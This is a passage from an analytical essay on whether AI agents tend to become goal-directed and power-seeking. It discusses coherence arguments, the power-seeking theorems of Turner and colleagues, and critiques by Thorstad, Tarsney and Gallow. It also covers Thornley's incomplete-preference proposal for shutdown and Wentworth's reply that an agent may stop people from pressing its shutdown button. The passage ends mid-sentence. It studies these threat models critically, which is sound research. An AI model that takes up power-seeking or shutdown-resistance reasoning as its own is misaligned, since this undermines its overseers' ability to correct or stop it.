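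An agent without goals also merely lacks something, and goal-directed machines sound dangerous. If Leslie is right, a few alarming cases might be enough for people to accept that intelligent agents become goal-directed. How much the danger contributes is less clear. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three experiments in which danger made people more willing to assert and endorse unfamiliar generics. The effect may be smaller than earlier work suggested.

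People also take a generic to cover more cases than they require before accepting it. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, psychologists told people what percentage of an unfamiliar kind of animal had some property. People often accepted the generic when the figure was 50, 30 or even 10 per cent, particularly if the property was dangerous or characteristic. When the psychologists instead gave people the generic and asked them to estimate the percentage, the answers were often close to 100.

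A writer with evidence about a tenth of agents could therefore leave readers believing something about all of them. This may be how Shah's readers came to believe a universal claim that perhaps nobody had made. People gave more realistic estimates for familiar animals, but few readers are familiar with superintelligent agents.

Small changes of wording also affect how broadly readers interpret a claim. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two language models how widely findings from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Findings in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than the same findings as generics. Laypeople rated the generics as applying more broadly than most scientists did, and the language models' ratings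 were higher still. "The agents we trained pursued goals" and "trained agents pursue goals" may describe the same experiment, but readers will probably take the generic version to cover more agents.

A generic can also suggest a cause. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that the sentence "women are submissive" is objectionable even if most women in some society defer to men, because it suggests that they defer because of their nature and not their circumstances. "Intelligent agents become goal-directed" similarly suggests that intelligence is the cause. Someone whose evidence comes from reward training can avoid suggesting this by mentioning the training.

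### A push that something else can stop

Something might push every intelligent agent toward having goals even if many agents never come to have them, just as a tug still pulls on a ship that the tide holds in place. Mill described how such forces combine. Each continues to produce its own effect, but an observer sees only the total. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright developed this idea in terms of capacities, which a thing carries from one setting to another.

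Grace makes a claim of this kind about coherence, stressing that an incentive for something, all else equal, does not mean that it will happen. She notes that people still make the inconsistent choices of the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure towards coherence cannot be very strong in their case. She suggests that other forces may even have favoured apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

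Someone could give an explanation like that for any agent that fails to become goal-directed, which is the main weakness of claims about tendencies. If an unnamed obstacle can always explain the failure, no agent counts as evidence against the claim. People who make such a claim should therefore name the obstacles in advance and predict what will happen without them.

If nobody can remove the obstacles, a comparison may still help. A ship with a tug pulling it against the tide drifts more slowly than a similar ship without one. If, across many settings, agents under some pressure are no more goal-directed than similar agents without it, it becomes hard to believe that the pressure pushes them toward goals.

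Causes do not always add up in this way. Mill contrasted mechanical forces with chemistry, where hydrogen and oxygen lose their properties and become water. Nobody could have predicted water's properties by studying the two gases separately. If the pressures on an agent combine like chemicals, researchers who have measured the effect of one pressure under one training method cannot assume that it will have the same effect under another, and would have to test the combination.

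Adding "other things being equal" to a claim about agents may not make it much more exact. *Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that many scientific generalisations that people have understood as having this qualification are in fact generics. If that is also true of claims about agents, they have all the difficulties of other generics, such as "ducks lay eggs".

### From weak goals to strong ones

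Grace restricts her claim further, because she doubts that there is any push on agents with no goals at all. How much this matters depends on the share of agents that start with weak goals, *w*. If a share *s* of those agents become strongly goal-directed, and no other agents do, the share of all agents that end up with strong goals is *w* × *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 80 per cent. If 90 per cent of agents start with weak goals, 72 per cent of all agents end up with strong ones. If only 20 per cent start with weak goals, 16 per cent of all agents end up with strong ones. The pressure is equally effective in both cases, but a majority of agents become strongly goal-directed only if more than 62.5 per cent start with weak goals.

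Agents may also acquire strong goals without first having weak ones. If builders gave strong goals to a tenth of the agents that had no weak goals, the share of all agents with strong goals would rise from 72 to 73 per cent where weak goals are common, and from 16 to 24 per cent where they are rare.

The calculation answers Grace's question to Shah about a mix of agents. An argument that works on only some of them does support a partial or probabilistic move toward goal-directedness for the whole mix, provided that some agents have weak goals and nothing cancels the effect. But the size of the move depends on *w*, which coherence arguments do not supply. Two people could therefore agree about the strength of the pressure and still disagree about whether to expect 72 per cent or 16 per cent. Grace came to think that Shah had only meant to talk about *w*, or "what fraction of existing things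 are weakly goal directed".

### Four senses of "partly goal-directed"

The 72 per cent in this example is a share of agents, but "partly goal-directed" can also describe a single agent. A report that a group of agents is half goal-directed after training would fit four quite different groups.

| What "half" refers to | How each agent behaves | How the agents compare | What happens if someone trains one of them again from the start |
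|---|---|---|---|
| The degree in each agent | It pursues its goal half-heartedly in every situation | All are alike | It turns out the same |
| The share of agents | It pursues its goal fully or not at all | Half pursue goals and half do not | It turns out the same |
| The probability for each agent | It pursues its goal fully or not at all | About half pursue goals and half do not | It may turn out the other way |
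| The range of situations | It pursues its goal fully in half of all situations and not in the rest | All are alike | It turns out the same |

If half the agents in a group have goals after one round of training, we can't tell whether those agents were always going to have goals or acquired them by chance. We can find out only by running further rounds of training.

A probability may also express an observer's uncertainty about a single machine. If she thinks there is a 16 per cent chance that it has strong goals, she thinks it may have strong goals or none, not that it has weak ones. Someone planning safety precautions would need to prepare for strong goals, and might plan differently for a machine that was certain to be slightly goal-directed.

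A tester can try only some of the situations an agent may meet, and so can easily miss that the agent pursues a goal in only a limited range of them. Shah's table-reading program would pass any test that used only the ordinary rules of noughts and crosses. In a comment under Grace's post, Htarlov suggested that GPT-3 could, in a broad sense, be described as caring about following its current prompt. If so, it may pursue one thing throughout a conversation and something unrelated in the next.

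Because of these differences, the sentence "the agents moved toward goal-directedness" can be true in one sense and false in another. Suppose ten agents each score 0.5 on a scale of goal-directedness from 0 to 1. After training, three score 1 and seven score 0.4. The average has risen from 0.5 to 0.58, and the share of fully goal-directed agents from none to 30 per cent. But seven of the ten have become less goal-directed, so the sentence is false of most of them. Even those seven might have improved on the tasks they trained on and got worse at everything else.

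Suppose instead that all ten rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The sentence is then true of every agent. But if an agent has to score at least 0.8 to count as goal-directed, the share of goal-directed agents is still zero.

Grace guessed that agents generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. The alternative she considered was that average goal-directedness rises while any individual agent is about as likely to become less goal-directed as more.

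Her reason was that such reforms probably leave an agent much as it was. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It will more likely settle on exactly twelve than develop a wish to ride a dolphin. With a fixed rate, it wants much the same things as before and wastes less in getting them. In a world with plenty of balls and no dolphins, the wish to ride one might make it more coherent but much less goal-directed.

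Grace called this an initially plausible hypothesis. A rise in average goal-directedness would fit both her hypothesis and the alternative, and the average can also rise when agents without goals disappear and the rest stay the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the same agents over time.

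## Counting possible agents and what "most" depends on

Nobody can draw a random sample from all the intelligent agents that could exist, since nobody has built most of them. Some researchers have instead considered every goal an agent might have and tried to work out which action serves each goal best. If one action is best for most goals, that seems to be a reason to expect it from an agent whose goal we don't know.

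*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known result of this kind. Several AI researchers had speculated that highly intelligent machines would seek power in pursuit of almost any objective, while others thought this idea came from imagining machines as people. The paper showed that such a tendency can arise from the layout of an environment, without assuming that the agent has humanlike instincts.

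### Four orderings out of six

The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. In each state it picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

In the smallest example, an agent can go left to state A or right to a fork, where it can choose between states B and C. It stays forever in whichever of the three it reaches. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the reward at the fork doesn't matter. If A, B and C have different rewards, there are six ways to rank them.

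| Highest reward | Middle | Lowest | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | Left |
| A | C | B | Left |
| B | A | C | Right |
| B | C | A | Right |
| C | A | B | Right |
| C | B | A | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six rankings, because it lets the agent pick the better of two states. In the other two rankings, A ranks above both of those states, so going left is optimal.

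At least as many rankings must favour right as favour left. Exchanging the rewards of A and B in either ranking that favours left puts B at the top, so the new ranking favours right. The two rankings that favour left become two different rankings that favour right, and the two with C at the top also favour right.

The general theorem uses the same argument. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after going left into part of what it could do after going right. Suppose also that the agent can reach those states only by going left or right. Then, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make going right optimal as make going left optimal. Turner and colleagues call this "most", although their definition allows an even split.

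These conditions exclude many cases. A critic in an online discussion pointed out that the theorems don't apply in a state where the agent can take an action and then undo it. Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy, and prove a further result that covers more environments if the agent cares only about long-run average reward. In one of their examples, the video game Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost has one move that leads to a single "game over" state, while the other moves keep thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

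They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across a range of reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the fork has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

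### When the majority reverses

Now suppose that A has the highest reward 70 per cent of the time, and B and C each have it 15 per cent of the time. Left is then optimal in 70 per cent of cases, although right is still optimal in four of the six rankings.

The theorem holds even for this distribution, because it compares the distribution with rearranged copies of itself. There are three versions, with A, B or C as the usual favourite. Right is optimal 30 per cent of the time when A is the usual favourite and 85 per cent of the time when B or C is, so two versions out of three favour right. That may help someone who has no idea which version describes the agents she will meet. If she knows that A is the usual favourite, she should expect an agent to go left.

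Turner and colleagues use "most" in a sense that gives every rearrangement equal weight, but they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. They also say that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count ignores. However, they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

### A population of optimisers

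Every agent in this count already chooses the best action for its reward function. The count can therefore show what agents with goals would tend to do, but not how many agents have goals or whether an agent without them would acquire any. In Grace's terms, it starts with agents that already have strong goals. This is why the result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Shah co-wrote, is consistent with his earlier post.

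We can count the twitching robot only as an agent that gives every state the same reward. Left and right are then equally good, so the robot doesn't add to the count for either.

Even among optimisers, the link between power and behaviour is weaker than it seems. In an early post about the work, Turner wrote that one relationship he had shown between power and useful actions was "a bit tautological", and that he would soften his language. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average, so a few very good possibilities can raise it without making the action best in most cases.

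Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the argument to agents that don't optimise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers any procedure that makes a choice according to some setting, which might be a utility function or just a number. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. In one example, the procedure picks A if the setting is 1 and B if it is any whole number from 2 to 6, so five of the six settings lead to B. A "stubborn" procedure picks A at every setting, so it isn't retargetable and the result doesn't cover it.

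The extension matters because, as Turner and colleagues had cautioned, the policies that real systems learn are rarely optimal. It also covers agents without goals, but it doesn't show that they acquire any. When the six settings in the example are equally likely, the procedure usually picks B simply because five of them lead to B. But if whoever chooses the settings picks 1 seven times out of ten, the procedure will pick A seven times out of ten.

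### What the utilities are about

The three-state example assumes that the agent cares about which state it ends up in. Shah's argument depended on letting the agent care about its entire history, including each of its actions. One reviewer of his post thought that if a utility function were drawn at random from all those over complete histories, with each equally likely, maximising it would be unlikely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

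For example, suppose a robot can twitch or stay still in each of ten seconds. There are 1,024 possible histories, and each gets its own random value. Every history is equally likely to have the highest value, so a robot that follows the best one will look as if it were tossing a coin every second. This behavior is typical under random utility functions over histories but unusual under random utility functions over states.

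The same change can remove the advantage of going right. Suppose the agent always presses one of two buttons after its first move. At the fork, one button leads to B and the other to C, but in state A the buttons do nothing. An agent that cares only about states has three possibilities to rank, and two of them involve going right. An agent that also cares about which button it pressed has four, and still only two involve going right. If all rankings are equally likely, going right is optimal for this second agent half the time.

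In the title of Turner's post *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, "VNM-coherent" means that the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The "when" is needed because preferences over states and preferences over histories can both satisfy the axioms, so coherence alone doesn't determine what most coherent agents do.

The count also changes if someone divides the outcomes more finely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can explore but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the argument for avoiding shutdown becomes an argument for entering Dreamland.

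The three-state example shows the effect on a small scale if A is the shutdown state and someone replaces it with three different dreams.

| What the agent ranks | Possibilities after going left | Possibilities after going right | Share of equally likely rankings in which right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| States A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Histories, including buttons that do nothing | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
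| Three dreams, B and C | 3 | 2 | 2/5 |

Thorstad sees two ways to respond. One is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers could deal with the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would notice all the dreams are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second response, but if the number of dreams doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it matters that shutdown is only one state.

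A defender could answer that the futures open to a working machine differ in ways that agents care about, while the dreams do not. That may well be true, but it depends on knowing what actual agents care about, and counting was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

### Goals drawn at random

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models complete ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. He assumes that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, a condition he calls symmetry. With three outcomes A, B and C, symmetry makes all six rankings equally likely, so A cannot be the favourite 70 per cent of the time. He also requires that no region of possible utility functions have zero probability.

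Symmetry is a reasonable way to express ignorance once someone has listed the outcomes, but it doesn't determine how to list them. If the list is A, B and C, the agent has a one in three chance of going left. Replacing A with the three dreams raises that chance to three in five. A person who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to use one list than the other.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He is sceptical of Yudkowsky's argument that enough optimisation would make any agent look like an expected utility maximiser. He also thinks it is far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI system must have goals, although he expects people to choose to build systems that do. His conclusions about power, like those of Turner and colleagues, apply only once people have made that choice.

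Within those limits, Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He also proves that no notion of power for which this is true can rank every pair of options an agent might face. So in many situations, the idea can't be used to predict what an agent will do without knowing something about what it wants. He thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

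A change to the three-state example suggests why. Suppose the fork on the right leads to A as well as to B and C. Going right is now at least as good as going left under all six rankings, because the agent can still get to A. It therefore no longer matters how likely each ranking is. An agent that could bring about any outcome without giving up anything it cared about would be in a similar position.

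Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires but reaches a less alarming conclusion. He finds that instrumental rationality, or choosing effective means to one's ends, somewhat biases an agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports that Gallow found a third bias, towards keeping options open.

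The bias against chance arises because a gamble is never worth more than its best possible outcome. Suppose an expected utility maximiser can have an apple, a pear, or a coin toss between the two. The toss is worth the average of the values the agent puts on the fruits, so one of the fruits is always at least as good and the agent never needs to choose the toss.

These biases can favor different actions. An action that opens up more choices is the first step of more plans, so it has more chances to be part of the best one. But Gallow wrote in an online discussion of his draft that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, and that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Random desires therefore do not necessarily lead to power-seeking, even in an agent that is perfectly rational about means.

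### The goals that real processes produce

Thorstad objects that these theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Turner and colleagues show that rearranging a desirable reward function could produce many undesirable ones. Thorstad thinks this shows at most that designers should use some judgement. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and anyone who thinks designers will choose badly has to argue for that separately.

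Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and 18 of them put a crime first. The longer list doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, he argues, an agent that wants to be shut down isn't necessarily lucky to have that preference just because most rearrangements of its values would remove it.

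This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability. Thorstad is less convincing about the probabilities themselves. He expects a superintelligent agent to need far less than perfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As part of his case that AI systems learn such things, he notes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is some evidence that the model understands why this would be wrong, but much weaker evidence about how a more capable agent would act when it had something to gain.

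The larger the majority, the more uneven the weighting has to be to reverse it. Suppose that staying switched on leads to any of 1,000 end states, and shutting down leads to one. If every end state is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, staying on is best 1,000 times out of 1,001. Shutdown would have to be more than 1,000 times as likely to be the favourite as each of the other end states to reverse this majority.

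That margin is ample if goals arise more or less at random. But designers could train an agent to usually prefer shutdown, whether there are ten other end states or ten million. They might also fail, or accidentally train it to prefer staying on. We can't tell which will happen from the number of other states.

Training and natural selection favour some outcomes over others, so equal weights don't represent the resulting agents well. To find better weights, researchers would have to run such a process many times and record what the agents it produces pursue. The theorems could then help predict what agents with those goals would do in a new environment. Researchers would also need to record the runs that produced agents with no goals, because a count of reward functions leaves those agents out.

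## Pressure on a single agent to become more coherent

Turner and colleagues counted agents whose goals were fixed from the start, whereas Grace's argument is about how an agent with muddled preferences comes to have more orderly ones. Grace points out that a coherence argument can't change an agent by itself, so something in the world has to respond to the losses it describes. The agent may reform itself, the people or training process that produce it may make it more coherent, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. She works out only the first and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through.

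### How an agent might reform itself

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, so the extra dollar buys nothing.

This behavior would make sense if the program liked agreeing to things or enjoyed talking to the gym's sales program. But suppose it really wants the user to have money and a membership, preferably a good one, and it weighs these wants differently from one comparison to the next. Its current policy gives away money for nothing, so its own preferences give it a reason to change, and the natural change is to weigh its wants consistently.

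Having a reason isn't enough. The AI Impacts page lists roughly what else has to be true before an agent reforms without outside help:

1. The agent can detect the fault.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
3. The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
4. The agent is in a position to change its own preferences.

The fault can be hard to detect because it lies in how preferences relate to one another, and none of the program's three decisions looks wrong by itself. An agent that compares a hundred options in pairs has 161,700 groups of three in which its preferences could be circular, and it may have no list of its preferences to search.

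The second condition depends on the agent's surroundings. The agent that traded fruit in a circle lost three cents a round. If a trader exploits it for one round a year, and repairing its preferences costs a dollar in computing time, the repair will take more than 33 years to pay for itself. As for the fourth condition, a program running on a company's servers may have no access to its own settings. If each condition held for half of all agents, independently of the others, only one in sixteen would meet all four. The AI Impacts page acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

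An agent's makers can correct its incoherence when the agent can't. A user who loses a dollar a week because of a program's incoherence has as much reason to fix it as the program does. But makers also correct agents that are already coherent. In one of Grace's examples, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then her AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences are coherent, but she and the AI together could have done better. The AI Impacts page therefore suggests that makers probably have no separate motive to make an AI coherent. They want its preferences to match their own, which will make it coherent only as far as they are.

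An agent with no preferences has none to repair, so it won't reform itself. But its behaviour can still annoy the people who built it, and they can change it. Grace thinks this probably creates a pressure towards coherence similar to that from self-reform.

### Does reform make an agent more goal-directed?

The twitching robot is coherent in at least one sense, so it takes a further argument to get from coherence to goals. Grace offers four hypotheses about a wide range of reform processes:

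1. A reformed agent tends to resemble its earlier self, with less conflict.
2. More coherent strategies waste less, and so pursue goals more forcefully on average.
3. Agents therefore generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, and not merely on average.
4. Reform rarely produces agents without goals, such as the one that twitches.

She supports them with thought experiments rather than measurements. In her main one, a creature is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. If it buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls and then sells it for ten, it loses five blue balls each time, or a hundred over twenty rounds. The losses stop if it settles on a price of twelve and refuses to pay more or accept less. This example fits the first two hypotheses.

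The creature could also stop the losses by buying a red ball only for ten blue balls or fewer and selling one only for fifteen or more. It would then never lose blue balls by buying and reselling, and it would never have to decide what a red ball is worth between those limits. The losses therefore give it a reason to avoid bad trades, but not necessarily to settle on a single exchange rate.

The first hypothesis also depends on what form the creature's preferences take. Grace suggests that they might be comparisons between pairs of things, or rules that match situations to actions. Suppose they are rules, and the creature happened to buy its red ball on a Tuesday and sell it on a Wednesday. The smallest repair might be to add "on Tuesdays" to one of the rules. The creature's preferences would then be coherent, but it would still lose as many blue balls as before.

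For the second hypothesis, Grace imagines two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. If one drives north for an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and the other drives south for an hour at the same speed, they finish where they started. If they agree on either direction, they get 120 kilometres away in the same time. But they could also agree to stay at home, which would end the conflict without taking them anywhere. Removing waste makes an agent more forceful only if it still wants roughly what it wanted before, so the second hypothesis depends on the first. The third hypothesis combines the two and fails wherever the first does.

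The fourth depends on what agents want at the start. Grace expects AI systems that have anything like preferences to begin by caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. If they became more coherent, they would probably still pursue these things, but more shrewdly. That is plausible for systems that people train to earn money or points, though Grace accepts that someone could deliberately create a coherent twitching creature.

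### Why count the loss as the mistake?

In her reply to Shah, Grace assumed that an incoherent agent has reason to reform, but noted that this wasn't clear to her and explained why in a separate post. The agent with circular preferences ends a round of trading three cents poorer, and it likes money. But it considered each of the three swaps worth more than the cent it paid, so by those preferences it is better off. It could decide either that the swaps were a mistake or that losing three cents this way is good.

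She made the problem clearer with an example about prices. Suppose an agent has four apples and values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It is willing to sell two apples at $2 each and spend the $4 on four apples at $1 each, which leaves it with six. It is equally willing to sell all four at $1 each and buy two at $2 each. Since it is indifferent to these trades, it is implicitly indifferent between having two, four and six apples.

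An inconsistency in one valuation can spread to others. If an agent values an apple at both $1 and $2, then a $2 loaf of bread is worth both two apples and one apple. Grace compared this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can justify any valuation can justify becoming less coherent as easily as more coherent.

Grace wasn't sure that one inconsistency always spreads to all of an agent's preferences. She observed that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between all things, and that people appear to become more coherent over time. She wanted an explanation that would also apply to AI systems.

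One possible explanation is that people trust some of their preferences more than others. Someone who finds she has paid three cents to get her own apple back will probably trust her preference for money and question her taste in fruit. An AI system may also trust some preferences more than others, but coherence arguments don't show that it must. This uncertainty matters less when the pressure comes from the system's makers or competitors. A company that counts its losses in dollars has no reason to consider every swap an improvement, even if each one satisfied its program's preferences.

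### An agent that can't compare its options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different problem in *There are no coherence theorems*. Even an agent determined to avoid losses may be able to do so without becoming an expected utility maximiser. His argument concerns the axiom of completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that people routinely violate this axiom in everyday life, although this is irrational under standard theory.

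Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two jars that each contain ten dollars will choose the first if someone adds a dollar to it. In Thornley's example, a person who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

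No expected utility maximiser has a gap like this. Let A be the egg with the extra dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. If having no preference meant assigning equal values, A and A-minus would both have the same value as B and therefore as each other, which contradicts her preference for A.

A trader might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. She starts with A, and he offers to swap it for B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers A-minus for B, and she may accept again. She ends up with the egg but not the dollar, though she could have kept both.

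Thornley's solution is a rule: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down.

| First offer, B for A | Second offer, A-minus for B | She ends with | Whether the rule allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Not made | A | Yes |
| Accepts | Refuses | B | Yes |
| Accepts | Accepts | A-minus | No, because she turned down A |

The rule never makes her act against a preference. When she refuses A-minus she keeps B, and she has no preference between them.

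Thornley gives a short proof that this holds more generally, for an agent that knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has strict preferences that are transitive and never run in a circle. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a later choice between Y and Z. It does this only if at least one of them is no worse than X. Now suppose the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, which forces the agent to take Z even though Z is worse than Y. Then both Y and Z are worse than X, so the agent would not have turned down X.

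An agent that follows this rule can still have goals, since it prefers A to A-minus and may work hard to get A. But it does not have strong goals in Grace's sense, because those require maximising expected utility. This agent avoids every sure loss without maximising expected utility, so the wish to avoid such losses is not enough to support the third line of her argument, that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser.

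### Whether the gaps close

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) try to identify such a pressure. Wentworth had earlier argued that a system with incomplete preferences need not lose anything, but he changed his mind. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
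| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would gain from trading some mushroom pizzas for pepperoni ones.

They can do this with a contract in which each gives up a veto. Suppose that in a hundred evenings they would normally end up with mushroom forty times, anchovy forty times and pepperoni twenty times. On ten of the mushroom evenings someone offers them anchovy, and on all forty anchovy evenings someone offers them pepperoni. Nobody makes more than one of these offers in an evening.

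| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Total for David | Total for John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 40 | 20 | 200 | 180 |
| Both always give way | 30 | 10 | 60 | 180 | 250 |
| John always gives way, David one time in four | 30 | 40 | 30 | 210 | 190 |

If both always give way, David loses too much anchovy. If a lottery makes him give way only a quarter of the time, they have anchovy as often as before on average, and ten mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, so both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a single agent with gaps of this kind has the same incentive to commit in advance, and that it will tend to fill the gaps until it maximises utility. They present the argument as intuitive, not rigorous, and admit it is odd that John and David ignore the future whenever they consider a swap but sign a contract for the sake of the future.

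Thornley's answer, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, depends on this oddity. If the pair know that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can accept the anchovy as a step towards it without a contract. If they don't know, they never find out what they missed, which Thornley compares to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Either way, they have no reason to change their preferences.

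In the remaining case, a far-sighted designer or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that a designer may then have a reason to fill gaps in those preferences, provided that some offers are more likely than others. If the agent is as likely to miss an improved A by choosing A as it is to miss an improved B by choosing B, making it always choose one of them doesn't help. But this is pressure on the agent's makers, who may have other aims. Thornley wants designers to leave certain gaps in place because he hopes the gaps will keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

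Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get. He suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because they were so small. In all of them, the agent is indifferent between filling its gaps and keeping them, perhaps because the examples leave out most of the trades a real agent might meet. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble and apply the same kind of rule to gambles. Another commenter, who had tried to build a money pump against such an agent, decided that he had misunderstood the rule. He came to think that it does protect the agent, though he was only about 80 per cent sure that he now understood it.

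Thornley conceded the point about indifference and called it a serious limitation of his shutdown proposal. If an agent has a gap between A and B and comes to prefer A, it will choose A in future, and its present preferences give it no reason to object. So even if an agent doesn't need to fill its gaps to avoid losses, it may have no reason to keep them.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gave Thornley's side a formal defence. Under Petersen's rule, an agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and excludes any that were worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

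Another worry is that such an agent's past choices will restrict its later ones until it behaves as if it had no gaps. Petersen shows that this restriction has a limit, even if the agent keeps discovering options it had never thought of. Suppose twelve options fall into three groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups. Under his assumptions, its choice will always remain arbitrary among at least three options, such as the best in each group.

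Petersen argues that the worry is misplaced for an agent that knows what choices lie ahead. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the hay arbitrarily.

Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the beginning. As he understands it, the agent picks a plan as soon as someone turns it on, and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. If the plan involves leaving its shutdown button unpressed, the agent may stop people from pressing the button.

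Wentworth's point matters most to anyone dealing with one such agent, because an arbitrary plan can be as hard to interrupt as a preferred one. The difference would show up in a group. If a hundred copies of the mule choose at random, some will go to the hay and some to the water, whereas a hundred copies of a mule that prefers hay will all go to the hay.

### The other axioms

Completeness is one of four axioms an agent must satisfy to count as an expected utility maximiser. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds that the argument fails for another of them, continuity. Roughly, continuity requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. An agent that breaks it might refuse to run any risk of some outcome C. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of C, and would still pay a penny if the chance were 1 per cent, 0.01 per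 cent or smaller still. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss.

Bales finds Thornley's argument about completeness less convincing. He suspects that the money pump does work for his own purpose, which is to model how an AI system behaves rather than establish how it makes decisions. According to Harris's summary, he also rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation and that people could predict what it would do if they knew it maximised expected utility. Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than finding the right formal model of its decisions.

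### How the pressure might vary

Grace thought the pressure was probably absent in agents with no goals and of unknown strength in the rest. An invented equation shows what a pressure like this could do. Let *g* be an agent's degree of goal-directedness, from 0 to 1, leaving aside the doubts about whether a single scale makes sense. Suppose it changes over time at the rate

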